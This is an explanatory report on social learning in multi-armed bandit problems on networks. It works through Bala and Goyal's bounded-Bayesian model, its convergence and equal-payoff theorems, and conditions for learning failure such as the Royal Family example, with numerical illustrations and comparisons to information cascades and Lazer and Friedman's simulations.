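# Social learning among myopic bandit players on networks: Bala and Goyal's model and Lazer and Friedman's best-action rule

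## What problem do bandit players on a network face?

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown payoffs, and can learn what an action pays only by taking it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. The player is like a gambler facing a row of machines, each with its own fixed but hidden rate of paying out. Statisticians and computer scientists, who call the actions "arms", have mostly studied a single gambler or algorithm. Economists and organisation researchers have studied a version with many players, who all face the same machines and can each see what some of the others play and win. Farmers considering a new crop are in roughly this position, as are shoppers who read one another's reviews. The main question is whether the group ends up on the best action or settles on a worse one.

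### Exploring, exploiting and the myopic player

Each choice in a bandit problem earns a payoff now and yields information that may improve later choices. A player exploits by taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and explores by taking another action for what its result may reveal. The two conflict whenever the action worth learning more about is not the one that looks best.

The conflict gets worse in a group, because the explorer takes the loss from a bad trial while everyone who sees the result benefits. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe agents who collectively need exploration but are individually reluctant to explore for the sake of others.

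A myopic, or greedy, player always takes the action that looks best now and never tries one in order to learn. She may weigh every result perfectly and still put no value on information that would only help her later.

Assuming that players are myopic is partly a modelling convenience. Fully rational players on a network would have to guess what their neighbours have seen and would be tempted to let others experiment, which soon makes the mathematics unmanageable. Myopia also describes many real people's choices fairly well. For example, an online shop cannot force its customers to buy an unreviewed product for the benefit of later customers.

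Researchers measure the damage by regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best action:

regret after T rounds = T × (average payoff of the best action) − (sum of the average payoffs of the actions chosen)

With good bandit algorithms, regret grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of T. A learning failure occurs when a group settles permanently on an action that is not the best one, and regret then grows in proportion to T.

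### One player alone

A simple case comes from *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996), the working paper behind an article they published two years later. A player chooses between two actions. She knows that the safe action succeeds half the time. The new action succeeds with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and she does not know which. (Bala and Goyal leave these two numbers general; 0.6 and 0.4 are example values.) Suppose the true probability is 0.6, so the new action is better, and the player starts out 65% confident of this.

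Her estimate of the new action's success rate is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.53. This is higher than 0.5, so she tries it. In general, she prefers the new action whenever her confidence is above one half.

Her starting odds that the true rate is 0.6 rather than 0.4 are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. A success is 1.5 times as likely at 0.6 as at 0.4, so each success multiplies her odds by 1.5. Each failure multiplies them by 2/3. One success and one failure cancel, so only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters.

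At a tally of minus one, her odds are 1.24 and her confidence is 55%, so she continues with the new action. At minus two, her odds are 0.83 and her confidence is 45%. The new action's expected payoff is now 0.49, so she switches to the safe one. She never switches back, because the safe action succeeds half the time whichever hypothesis about the new action is true, and her odds therefore stay at 0.83 however long she plays it.

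The chance that the tally ever falls two steps below its present level is 4/9. To derive this, let r be the chance that it ever falls one step. The next trial fails with probability 0.4, which lowers the tally by one step. Otherwise it succeeds, and the tally must then fall two steps, which happens with probability r². So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², which has the solutions 2/3 and 1. The tally drifts upwards on average, so it has some chance of never falling, and r = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. To fall two steps, the tally must fall one step twice, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9.

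A player who starts with the right opinion and interprets the evidence correctly still permanently abandons the better action 44% of the time. Sixteen per cent of such players abandon it after their first two trials, and about a third have done so by the tenth. Averaged over all such players, regret is about 44 successes per 1,000 rounds, and it keeps growing at that rate.

A player who starts out more confident in the new action is less likely to abandon it when it is better. One who starts at 90% gives up only at a tally of minus six, which happens with probability (2/3)⁶, about 9%. But if the true rate is 0.4, she takes 30 trials on average to abandon the new action, against 10 for the player who starts at 65%. Both are certain to abandon it eventually, because a player who wrongly favours the new action keeps receiving evidence against it. Only a wrong preference for the safe action can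 last, since playing that action produces no evidence about the new one.

When the player quits the new action, one more trial of it would lower her expected successes in that round by about 0.01. Learning that it really succeeds 60% of the time would raise her expected successes by 0.1 in every later round. With many rounds ahead, the trial is worth making, but a myopic player declines it because she considers only the current round.

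The trap does not depend on a safe action or on starting beliefs. Suppose a player tries each of two unknown actions once and then always picks the one with the higher average. If the better action fails and the other succeeds, she never returns to the better one, because its average stays at zero while the worse action's average stays above zero. With true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, that opening alone has probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

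Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the general condition behind the trap, which they call a decoy. A decoy is a false set of payoffs in which an inferior action would be the best one and pays exactly what it pays in reality. In the lone player's problem, the decoy has the new action succeeding 40% of the time and the safe action half the time. The safe action would then be best, and since it really does succeed half the time, playing it can never reveal the error.

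Slivkins and his co-authors proved that, when there are finitely many possible accounts of the payoffs, a player who only exploits can get stuck forever if a decoy exists. If there is none, her regret grows only logarithmically. Suppose, for instance, that the lone player knew that the two success rates added up to 1.1. After enough tries of the action that succeeds half the time, she would learn that the other succeeds 60% of the time, and she would switch.

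### Who sees whom

A network records which players can see one another. A player's neighbourhood is the set of players, including herself, whose actions and payoffs she sees. A path is a chain of links from one player to another, and its length is the number of links. A network is connected if information can pass along a path from any player to any other. Density is the share of possible links that exist.

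If six players, A to F, sit in a circle and each watches the person on either side, the network is a ring. A's neighbourhood is F, A and B, and the shortest path from A to D, directly opposite, has three links. Removing the link between F and A turns the ring into a line with A and F at its ends, five links apart. If everyone watches everyone, the network is complete. If the six instead sit at two tables of three, and each watches the other two at their table, there are as many links as in the ring, but nothing that happens at one table can affect the other, so the network is not connected.

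| Six players | Links | Density | Average shortest path | Longest shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 15 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Line | 5 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Two tables of three | 6 | 0.40 | no path between tables | no path between tables |

Links in Bala and Goyal's model can run one way, so a hundred people may watch one player who watches none of them. A network is therefore connected only if a chain of links runs in both directions between every pair of players.

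If players see only their neighbours' own actions and payoffs, as in Bala and Goyal's model, A's results never reach D directly. They can lead B to try the new action, B's results can lead C to try it, and D then sees C's results. If players instead copy solutions, a good one can pass along a whole path unchanged.

### How neighbours can help or harm

Suppose the lone player from the example has a neighbour who starts out 90% confident in the new action, and the two see all of each other's results. When their joint tally falls to minus two, she stops trying the new action, but he carries on and she keeps watching. If his results bring the tally back up, she returns to it. Both give up for good only if the tally reaches minus six, so her chance of ending on the wrong action drops from 44% to 9%. She chooses the same way as before, but her neighbour keeps producing evidence after she stops.

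If she instead has a neighbour who, like her, starts out 65% confident, the two always hold the same beliefs and so always stop together. If both fail in the first round, which has probability 0.16, each sees two failures and stops at once, although either of them alone would have seen one failure and gone on. The long-run chance that the pair gets stuck is again exactly 4/9, so neither player is safer than she was alone. As a group they do worse, because they share every run of bad luck. Linked players both end on the wrong action 44% of the time, while two separate players both do so with probability 16/81, about 20%.

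Copying can do similar harm even without bad luck. If players adopt the best solution they can currently see, a decent one may spread to everybody before anyone finds a better one, and the group loses the variety that might have produced it.

### Why this is not an information cascade

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives another well-known economic account of how sensible people can all end up making the wrong choice. It opens with an example in which 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private hint, and the hints are all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's hint, finds that it cancels her own, and follows general opinion to A. She would have chosen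 A whatever her hint was, so her choice reveals nothing about it. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and all 100 end up at A.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently worked out the same mechanism and named it an informational cascade. A cascade starts when a person's action no longer depends on her private information. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and if the first two adopt, everyone after them does too.

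The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance that the crowd ends up right as p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)), where p is the chance that one person's hint is correct. For p = 0.6 the result is 63%, so watching everyone else adds three percentage points to the 60% a person would reach using only her own hint.

Bandit players on a network see payoffs, but an action that nobody takes produces no payoffs to learn from. Information cascades arise because people see what others chose but not what they knew or what payoffs they got. If everyone could see everyone's private signals, the crowd would settle on the right choice in the long run. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, point out that a central planner with everyone's information would only need to exploit that information in a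 cascade model, but would also need to explore in a bandit problem.

The two problems can occur together. The 2021 survey describes an example from Cao, Han and Hirshleifer in which people have private hints and can also see all past payoffs. Action a pays 1 or −1 and action b pays 2 or −2. All four combinations are equally likely, and a single trial reveals an action's payoff exactly. If early hints lead people to a and it pays 1, they may stay there permanently, because b has an expected payoff of zero when no hint favours it, even though it would pay 2 half the time.

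In Bala and Goyal's model, only the bandit problem can arise, because players learn from their neighbours' payoffs and, by assumption, infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. Players therefore don't treat an action's popularity as evidence that it is good.

### Two models of the problem

Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. All players act at once in every round. Each player keeps the whole record of actions and payoffs in her neighbourhood, combines it with her starting beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that then looks best. This report calls this the full-history rule. Bala and Goyal proved that in a connected society all players earn the same in the long run. They then looked for conditions on starting beliefs and on the network under which this common payoff is the highest available, a result called complete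 learning. The conditions they found are sufficient, and they acknowledged that they did not have a full characterisation.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a computer simulation in 2007 with a much cruder player. Under their best-action rule, a player keeps only the best solution it has found or copied and forgets the rest. They ran the same population on different networks and compared how good its solutions were after a short time and after a long one, but proved no theorems. They were particularly interested in efficient networks, where information spreads quickly, usually because the paths are short.

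Lazer and Friedman's model only loosely fits the description in Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's 2023 paper, which presents both models as "a network of myopic learners" who face the same bandit problem and observe one another's actions and rewards. Lazer and Friedman's players search an NK landscape, an artificial problem with N yes-or-no components in which the value of each component depends on K others. One try reveals a solution's value exactly, so no player ever gives up a good solution after a run of bad luck, the way the lone player gave up the new action. The difficulty is that there are so many solutions that nobody will ever try most of them. A group gets stuck when everyone holds the same solution and no small change improves it, even if a much better one exists elsewhere.

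## How do Bala and Goyal's players learn, and why do they end up earning the same?

Bala and Goyal generalized the single-player problem to any number of actions, many possible hypotheses about the actions' payoffs, and any pattern of who sees whom. Their proof that all players end up earning the same makes only one assumption about the network, which is that it is connected.

### States, actions and neighbours

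A state is one complete account of how the world might be, covering every action. There are finitely many states and finitely many actions. One state is true and never changes, but nobody knows which one it is. If a player takes action x in state θ, the chance of outcome y is φ(y; x, θ), and her reward depends on x and y. (For outcomes that vary continuously, such as crop yields, φ is a density.)

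The lone player's problem had two states, one for each possible success rate of the new action. An ordinary bandit problem fits the same scheme. If three crops can each independently be good or bad, there are eight states, one for each combination. Trying a crop then changes a player's opinion of that crop only. The model also covers cases in which the result of one action tells a player something about another.

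Each player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every state. Priors may differ between players, but each must give every state a positive probability, because no amount of evidence could raise a probability of zero. There may be infinitely many players, although each has finitely many neighbours.

After each round, a player updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the actions and outcomes of everyone in her neighbourhood:

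new μ(θ) = μ(θ) × L(θ) / [sum over all states θ′ of μ(θ′) × L(θ′)]

L(θ) = product of φ(z; x, θ) over everyone in the neighbourhood

Here μ(θ) is the probability she gave to state θ before the round, and x and z are the action and outcome of one member of her neighbourhood. L(θ) is the probability of everything she has just seen if θ is the true state.

Player A's neighbours in the ring of six are F and B. All start 65% confident that the new action is better, and try it. F and A succeed and B fails. If the new action's true success rate is 0.6, the chance of these results is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is 0.4, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. A's confidence rises to 0.65 × 0.144 / (0.65 × 0.144 + 0.35 × 0.096), or 74%. If B had played the safe action instead, the chance of B's result would have been 0.5 in both cases and would have cancelled out, leaving A at 81%.

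A player gives a neighbour's result the same weight as her own. The order of the results doesn't matter either, so she needs to remember only her current beliefs, not the whole history.

### What the players ignore

Bala and Goyal call players who learn from payoffs but not from choices "bounded Bayesians".

Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, all 65% confident in the new action, and all try it in the first round. A and B fail and C succeeds. A sees both failures, falls to 45% and switches to the safe action. B sees all three results, is still 55% confident, and keeps trying the new action.

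A now sees B keep trying the new action after the same two failures that made A stop. If A knew B's prior and knew that B watches C, she could work out that C must have succeeded, because a third failure would have made B stop too. Adding C's success to her own record would put her back at 55%, even before she counted B's next result. In the model she doesn't make this inference, and she goes back to the new action only if B's later results are good enough.

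Like myopia, the assumption that players ignore what their neighbors' choices reveal kept the mathematics manageable and let Bala and Goyal separate the network's effect from strategic motives. They conceded that this rule may waste information, but noted that it is consistent, meaning that enough informative evidence still leads a player to the truth.

Goyal (2015), in *Networks in Economics*, a retrospective on the field, explained the simplification more bluntly. The original goal was to understand how fully rational people learn in a network, but the difficulty of working out what neighbours had seen forced the simplification. He also recalled Michael Rothschild's 1974 result that even a patient player who plans ahead will, with some probability, stop learning and settle on an inferior action, so myopia is not the only cause of getting stuck.

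There is some field evidence that people learn from their neighbours' payoffs. Goyal describes Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry's study of farmers in Ghana who were adopting a new agricultural technology. The farmers adjusted their inputs towards those of neighbours who had recently done particularly well. They showed no such pattern for another crop whose technology was already familiar, which suggests that they were learning and not merely imitating. The study supports the part of the rule that concerns payoffs, but leaves open whether farmers also infer anything from their neighbours' choices.

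### Why beliefs settle down

Before comparing players' earnings, Bala and Goyal had to show that each player's beliefs converge. Their proof uses a property of fair games.

Suppose the new action's true success rate is 0.6, and the lone player is weighing the odds that it is 0.4 instead. When she plays it, a success has probability 0.6 and multiplies these odds by 2/3, while a failure has probability 0.4 and multiplies them by 3/2. The average multiplier is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1. The odds in favour of the false rate therefore rise and fall, but their expected value next round always equals their current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If she plays the safe action, the odds do not change.

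The same holds for any action and any false state, provided that the same outcomes are possible in both states. The multiplier for outcome y is φ(y; x, false) / φ(y; x, true), and y occurs with probability φ(y; x, true). The average multiplier is therefore the sum of φ(y; x, false) over all outcomes, which is 1 because probabilities add up to 1. A player with several neighbours multiplies several such factors, and the average of the product is still 1 because the neighbours' outcomes are independent once the state is fixed.

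Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale that never falls below zero settles, with probability 1, on a finite value. Roughly, if it kept swinging between, say, 0.5 and 1 for ever, a gambler could repeatedly buy at 0.5 and sell at 1, and make an unlimited expected profit from a fair game with limited risk. That is impossible, so the odds must settle, and the player's beliefs settle with them. The convergence of beliefs is Theorem 3.1 of the 1996 working paper.

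Bala and Goyal applied the convergence theorem directly to the player's beliefs, treating them as the correct probabilities given everything the player has seen. Strictly speaking, they are not, because the player ignores what choices reveal. The argument from the odds reaches the same conclusion without this assumption.

Because the odds in favour of any false state converge to a finite number, no player ever becomes certain of something false, but she may never learn the truth. The lone player who stops trying the new action when her tally reaches minus two stays 45% confident in it for ever. Two players in the same network can settle on different beliefs.

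### Why payoffs become equal

The equal-payoff theorem (Theorem 3.2) compares what players earn on average per round once their beliefs have settled, though individual harvests or winnings still vary by luck. The proof has four steps.

1. Since there are only finitely many actions, each player takes at least one of them infinitely often. Any such action must look best under the beliefs she settles on. If another action looked strictly better in the limit, it would also look better from some round onwards, and she would stop taking the first one.

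2. A player learns the true average payoff of any action that she sees infinitely often, whether she takes it herself or a neighbour does. By the law of large numbers, the observed frequencies approach the true ones, so any state in which the action would pay a different average loses all its probability.

3. Suppose Ann watches Bob, Bob keeps taking one action for ever, and Ann keeps taking another. By step 2, Ann knows the true payoff of both. If hers paid less, she would prefer his, which contradicts step 1. So Ann's long-run payoff is at least as high as Bob's.

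4. In a connected network, a chain of links runs from Ann to any other player, and another chain runs back. Along the first chain, each player earns at least as much as the one she watches, so Ann earns at least as much as the player at its end. The second chain gives the opposite inequality, and their payoffs are therefore equal.

The links need not be mutual. Suppose A watches B, B watches C, and so on around a circle until F watches A. In the long run, each player earns at least as much as the player they watch, so all six must earn the same.

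If the chain of observation does not lead back to its start, players can end up earning different amounts. Suppose Ann watches Bob, who watches nobody. Bob starts out 65% confident in the new action, fails twice and gives it up. Ann, who started out 90% confident, sees his failures but keeps using it, and may earn 0.6 per round forever while Bob earns 0.5. She does at least as well as he does, as step 3 requires, but Bob can keep earning less because he doesn't watch her.

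When players have different tastes, the best action for one may not be best for another. Bala and Goyal report that their results still hold if the players of each taste form a connected network among themselves. For example, farmers on wet land would then all earn the same as one another, as would farmers on dry land.

The theorem covers only the limit, not how many rounds the players need to reach it. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) uses a similar argument about neighbours to study how fast players learn when they receive private signals and see their neighbours' actions. If a chain of links connects each player to every other, all players learn at the same rate, because each could make sure she learns at least as fast as any neighbour. That common rate has an upper limit, so a very large network does not learn much faster than a small one.

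Players can all earn the same payoff without earning the best one available. If all six players in the ring abandon the new action, each earns 0.5 per round forever, and the equal-payoff theorem holds just as it would if they all earned 0.6. This happens fastest if all six fail in the first round, since each then sees three failures and quits. The probability of that is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, but there are many ways they could all abandon the action later.

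The theorem rules out a permanent split between players on a good action and players on a worse one. So in a connected network, if one player stays with the best action forever, everyone else ends up earning the best payoff too. To show that a society learns the truth, it is therefore enough to find conditions under which there is one such player.

### When two actions can both survive

If no two actions are equally good, equal payoffs mean that everyone takes the same action in the long run. In the abstract of their 1998 article, Bala and Goyal call this outcome "social conformism". If two actions are equally good, the theorem allows players to settle on different ones, and whether they do depends on the network.

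The working paper gives an example with two groups, which may be easier to picture as two villages of k + 1 farmers who can grow maize or millet. A good crop succeeds with probability π > 1/2 and a bad one with probability 1 − π. Both crops are good, but nobody knows this. The first village starts out favouring maize and the second millet. Everyone sees everyone else in the same village, and η farmers in each village also see, and are seen by, η farmers in the other. The villages are connected when η is at least 1, and at η = k + 1 everyone sees everyone.

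Bala and Goyal proved (Proposition 5.1) that there is a positive probability that the first village grows maize for ever and the second grows millet for ever if

k − η + 1 > η / (2π − 1)

With π = 0.6 and one farmer on each side linked across, this becomes k > 1/0.2, so k must exceed 5 and each village needs at least seven farmers. The smallest sufficient village grows quickly with the number of cross-links and shrinks as the results become clearer:

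| Success rate of a good crop (π) | One farmer linked across (η = 1) | Two (η = 2) | Three (η = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 farmers | 13 farmers | 19 farmers |
| 0.75 | 4 farmers | 7 farmers | 10 farmers |
| 0.9 | 3 farmers | 5 farmers | 7 farmers |

Most maize growers never see millet and have no reason to switch as long as their own village's harvests are decent. But a maize grower on the boundary, who has a link to the millet village, sees one millet field each year as well as all the maize fields in her own village. She stays with maize as long as its successes minus failures, in the harvests she has seen, are at least equal to millet's.

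The proof allows for the millet grower she watches to succeed every year, which would add one to millet's tally each time. Her own maize need only break even after a good start. The other k maize growers each add 2π − 1 a year to maize's tally on average, or 0.2 if π = 0.6. Maize therefore stays ahead on average if 0.2k > 1, or k > 5. Bala and Goyal used the law of the iterated logarithm, which limits how far a run of luck can stray from its average, to show that maize can stay ahead in every year.

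The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In reality the millet grower also succeeds only a fraction π of the time, so the boundary farmer sees k + 1 maize trials for every η millet trials, all with the same success rate. Maize's lead therefore tends to grow whenever η is smaller than the number of farmers in the village. If everyone has a long run of good harvests at the start, the lead becomes large and has a good chance of never disappearing. The same applies to millet in the other village. Coexistence is therefore possible if at least one farmer in each village has no link to the other village, even in villages smaller than those in the table.

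When the two crops coexist, the boundary farmers keep seeing both succeed and learn that both are good. The other farmers never learn this about the crop they do not see. The boundary farmers keep their original crop because their evidence for it is always slightly stronger. With different luck, one of the crops can disappear from the same two villages.

Bala and Goyal proved (Proposition 5.2) that if every farmer sees every other, then with probability 1 they all plant the same crop forever after some finite time. The farmers share the same evidence, which reduces to a single number: maize's successes minus its failures, less the same difference for millet.

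Suppose π is 0.6, and the first village starts out 77% confident that maize is good and 50% confident that millet is, while the second village starts out with these confidences reversed. The villages then disagree only while the shared number lies between −2 and 2. At 3 or more everyone plants maize, and at −3 or less everyone plants millet.

While the farmers disagree, half of them plant each crop, and the number is as likely to rise as to fall. With 14 farmers, it typically moves by between three and four a year, so it soon leaves the middle range. Once everyone plants maize, the number rises by 2.8 a year on average, because maize is good and there is no new evidence for millet. A run of bad harvests may bring it back into the middle range, but each time it leaves there is some chance that it never returns, so eventually it leaves for good. Both crops are good in this example, so the farmers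 lose nothing by conforming.

To study the cases between these extremes, Bala and Goyal simulated two groups of ten (k = 9) and varied the number of cross-links. The more links there were, the less often both actions survived. A lower π made coexistence more likely, because each result is then less informative and the groups' initial differences of opinion last longer. This is consistent with the table, where a lower π requires bigger villages, because the table gives only the sizes for which the proof works. The proof allows for a pessimistic case, a neighbour who never fails, which becomes less realistic as π falls.

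Goyal and Bala (1998) published the results on two groups in a separate report, *Conformism and diversity under social learning*. The journal version, Bala and Goyal (2001), has the same title and adds differences in people's preferences as another influence on whether a society conforms.

### Four hundred farmers

Bala and Goyal also simulated 400 farmers on a 20 by 20 grid to see how an action spreads over time, which their theorems do not show. Each farmer has one plot and sees the eight plots around it. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so every farmer has eight neighbours. The farmers know that the old crop succeeds half the time, but not whether the new crop succeeds 45% or 55% of the time. The true rate is 55%. Only about 1% of the farmers start out confident enough to try the new crop.

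In a typical run, the share of farmers growing the new crop followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few farmers were left to switch. A logistic curve, the standard formula for this shape, fitted it with an R² of 0.987, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The economist Zvi Griliches found fits in the same range in his 1957 study of how hybrid corn spread among American farmers. Two runs in which outcomes were normally distributed, rather than simple successes or failures, gave R² values of 0.988 and 0.982.

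These close fits are weak evidence for this particular model, because a logistic curve also results from a simple epidemic, in which people pick up a habit through contact without learning anything about payoffs. Bala and Goyal noticed a more specific pattern in their simulations, where the gaps between the actual share and the fitted curve tended to persist from one round to the next. They attributed this persistence to local learning and proposed looking for it in real data as a possible test.

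They also made the new crop more profitable, with possible success rates of 43% and 57% and a true rate of 57%. The logistic fit was again close, at 0.99, and adoption took about half as long. Griliches had likewise found that more profitable corn spread faster.

In both versions of the simulation, though, a farmer adopts the new crop once she thinks it more likely than not to be the better one, however large the gain. Adoption was quicker in the second version because the evidence was clearer, not because the profit was larger. A farmer who starts 40% confident in the new crop needs to see three more successes than failures in the first version, which takes about 30 trials on average. In the second version she needs only two more successes than failures, which takes about 14 trials.

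On the grid, the new crop spread outward from a few points. In one run with the 45% and 55% rates, only three farmers tried it at the start. By round 25, one of them had given up after bad harvests, and small groups had formed around the other two. By round 50, the two groups had almost met and about 15% of the farmers had adopted the crop. That share rose to 41% by round 100 and nearly 100% by round 200. This pattern resembles what geographers such as Torsten Hägerstrand found when they mapped the spread of farming practices. It also follows from the counting rule, since a farmer who needs 30 trials waits about 30 rounds with one adopter next to her, but only about 10 with three.

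In a last simulation, the farmers chose among four crops. One was known to succeed half the time, one in fact succeeded 55% of the time, and two succeeded 60% of the time. The farmers' beliefs and first choices varied at random. Patches of the same crop formed quickly, and the better crops gradually displaced the worse ones until only the two best survived, each in its own areas. Watching their immediate neighbours was enough to sort the farmers into these areas, even though, unlike the two villages, they did not start out in separate groups with separate opinions.

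## When does a Bala and Goyal society settle on the wrong action?

A connected society learns completely if even one player stays with the best action forever, so it fails only if everyone gives that action up. Most of the examples below use the lone player's problem, in which the safe action succeeds half the time and the new one actually succeeds 60% of the time.

### Bad luck in a finite society

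Bala and Goyal argue that a finite society always has some risk of failure in this problem. Its most optimistic player is not certain that the new action is better, so some finite run of failures would make her give it up. If every trial by every player fails for that many rounds, she gives up, and so does everyone who started out less confident. This requires only finitely many failures, each with probability 0.4, so its probability is greater than zero.

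Suppose five of the six players in the ring start out 65% confident in the new action and the sixth 90% confident. If all six fail in the first round, each sees three failures, and the five stop trying the new action. The sixth stops only when she has seen six more failures than successes, so she continues alone and stops if she fails three more times. The probability of these nine failures is 0.4⁹, or about 0.026%. The ring can also settle on the wrong action after mixed results, so the full risk is larger.

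The argument proves little for a large society, because the chance that 100 players all fail at once is about 10⁻⁴⁰, and for infinitely many players it is zero. Bala and Goyal therefore turned to infinite societies and asked when the risk of settling on the wrong action disappears.

A society of any size can settle on the wrong action if every player starts out less than 50% confident that the new action is better, because nobody ever tries it. The network can also cause this, even when everybody starts out in favour of the new action.

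### The Royal Family

Bala and Goyal's example has infinitely many players on a line, numbered by the integers. Each sees herself and her two neighbours. Everyone also sees players 1 to 5, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. The society is connected because the family also sees its neighbours, so player 1 sees player 0 and player 5 sees player 6.

Such networks are common. Farmers watch neighbouring fields, but they may also all watch the same few large farms and research stations. Shoppers talk to friends and read the same one or two consumer magazines. Researchers follow their own specialism and the leading figures of the wider subject.

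All players start out between 50% and 9/13 (about 69%) confident in the new action, so they all try it in round one. If all five royals fail, a player far from the family sees those failures and three local results, her own and her two neighbours'. Even three local successes leave her with a tally of minus two. If she started out 65% confident, she is now 45% confident, as the lone player was when she quit. The table shows what happens to players far from the family, depending on their local results.

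| Local successes out of three | Share of players | Confidence without the family | Confidence after the family's five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 86% | 45% |
| 2 | 43% | 74% | 27% |
| 1 | 29% | 55% | 14% |
| 0 | 6% | 35% | 7% |

Local evidence alone would lead 94% of these players to carry on, but all of them stop once they also have the family's results. They stop because no player's starting confidence is above 9/13, which corresponds to odds of 2.25, and two net failures reduce those odds to exactly 1.

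From round two onwards, everyone takes the safe action. Infinitely many players succeeded with the new action in round one, and anyone who could see the whole line's results would know that it works 60% of the time. But each player sees at most eight results, including five that everyone sees.

The probability that all five royals fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. It does not depend on the size of the population, so the risk is at least 1% whether there are a thousand players or a billion.

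On an infinite line where everyone starts out 65% confident, the total risk of settling on the wrong action is also 1%. If even one royal succeeds in round one, the players with three local successes keep using the better action. The royal family's later bad luck adds up to some finite amount, and among infinitely many players, some always have enough local successes to outweigh it and never stop using that action. By the equal-payoff theorem, the rest of the society eventually joins them.

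A finite society with a Royal Family can also settle on the wrong action because of bad luck outside the family. Bala and Goyal simulated societies of 100 players with families of one to ten, and the chance of failure was as high as 0.2. Among small families, it tended to rise with family size. This may be because a larger family's results make up more of what every outsider sees, although its members are less likely to all have bad luck at once.

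Players who plan ahead can also settle on the wrong action. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), in the supplement to *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, put fully rational, forward-looking players on a similar network. Each gets one private hint about which of two actions is right, and then sees only her neighbours' choices, not their payoffs. If no hint can be very strong and the royal family is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows her own hint in the first round and copies the family from then on whenever all its members have chosen the same action. The royals' hints may all be wrong, and the chance of this depends on the size of the family, not the size of the public.

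### The same line without the family

Without the Royal Family, when each player sees only herself and her two neighbors, the infinite line learns completely. This follows from Bala and Goyal's Theorem 4.1, though the calculation for a lone player is enough to prove it in this case. They concluded that extra links can make a society worse off.

We can treat each player's results with the new action as a list fixed in advance, from which she reads the next entry each time she tries the action. As we found in the lone player's problem, the tally along such a list eventually falls below its starting point with probability 2/3, so it always stays at or above that point with probability 1/3.

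For a player and her two neighbours, the probability that none of their three lists ever shows more failures than successes is (1/3)³, or 1/27. Their combined tally then never falls below zero, whatever happens elsewhere on the line. A neighbour may stop for a while and start again, but this only delays the reading of her list. A player who starts out more than 50% confident therefore never has a reason to abandon the new action. Bala and Goyal call this probability λ, so here λ = 1/27.

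Players 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, which makes them locally independent. One such player's luck depends on three lists, the next one's on three others. The chance that none of m such players has lists good enough to keep her on the new action forever is therefore at most (1 − λ)ᵐ. If at least one of them does stay with it forever, the equal-payoff theorem brings everyone else to the best payoff. So

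probability of learning failure ≤ (1 − λ)ᵐ

On an infinite line, m is infinite and the probability is zero.

The general theorem allows any finite number of actions and states, and any connected network. Each of the m players must see at most K players, although Bala and Goyal note that these neighbourhoods may grow if they grow slowly enough. The m players must also start sufficiently confident in the true state. Other players may have any finite number of neighbours.

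How confident a player must be depends on how misleading the evidence can be. With probability 1, the misleading evidence in any list of results has a finite maximum, because the evidence favours the truth in the long run. A list therefore has a positive chance, δ, of never exceeding some fixed level of misleading evidence. A player sees at most K lists, so the chance that all of them stay within that level is at least δ to the power K, which serves as λ. If they do, a player confident enough to withstand that much misleading evidence from each list will never leave the best action. In the example with two actions, any confidence above 50% is enough.

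The proof works only because players infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. If a player took a neighbour's decision to stop using an action as evidence against it, she would be reacting to results from outside her neighbourhood, and what happens in separate neighbourhoods would no longer be independent.

### How quickly the risk falls in a ring

The bound also applies to a finite ring in which everyone initially favours the new action. A ring of 30 players contains 10 locally independent ones, so the bound is (26/27)¹⁰, or about 69%. It falls to 2.3% for 300 players and 0.001% for 900. From 366 players onwards, it is below the 1% risk that a society with the five-member Royal Family faces at any size.

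These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. The figure for 30 players is higher than the 44% risk of a lone player who starts out 65% confident. The bound is loose because its derivation requires that none of the three lists ever falls below zero. Players who start out 65% confident can tolerate one net failure, so for them the same reasoning gives λ = 1/9, which lowers the bound for 30 players to 31%.

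Bala and Goyal simulated rings of different sizes and found that the probability of settling on the wrong action fell quickly as the ring grew. A straight line closely fitted the logarithm of that probability plotted against the number of players, with R² above 0.99 when results were successes or failures and between 0.94 and 0.98 when they were normally distributed. Each extra player therefore cut the risk by about the same proportion, as in the formula.

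They took this fit as a sign that their bound is tight. The fit supports the shape of the formula but is weak evidence about the value of λ. With λ = 1/27, each extra player reduces the bound by about 1.3%, while players at 65% are guaranteed a reduction of nearly 4%.

### When a society with a Royal Family still learns

If everybody sees the same five players, no two players are locally independent. At most one player then counts toward the bound in Theorem 4.1, so the bound never reaches zero. Bala and Goyal found two other conditions under which an infinite society learns completely despite having a Royal Family.

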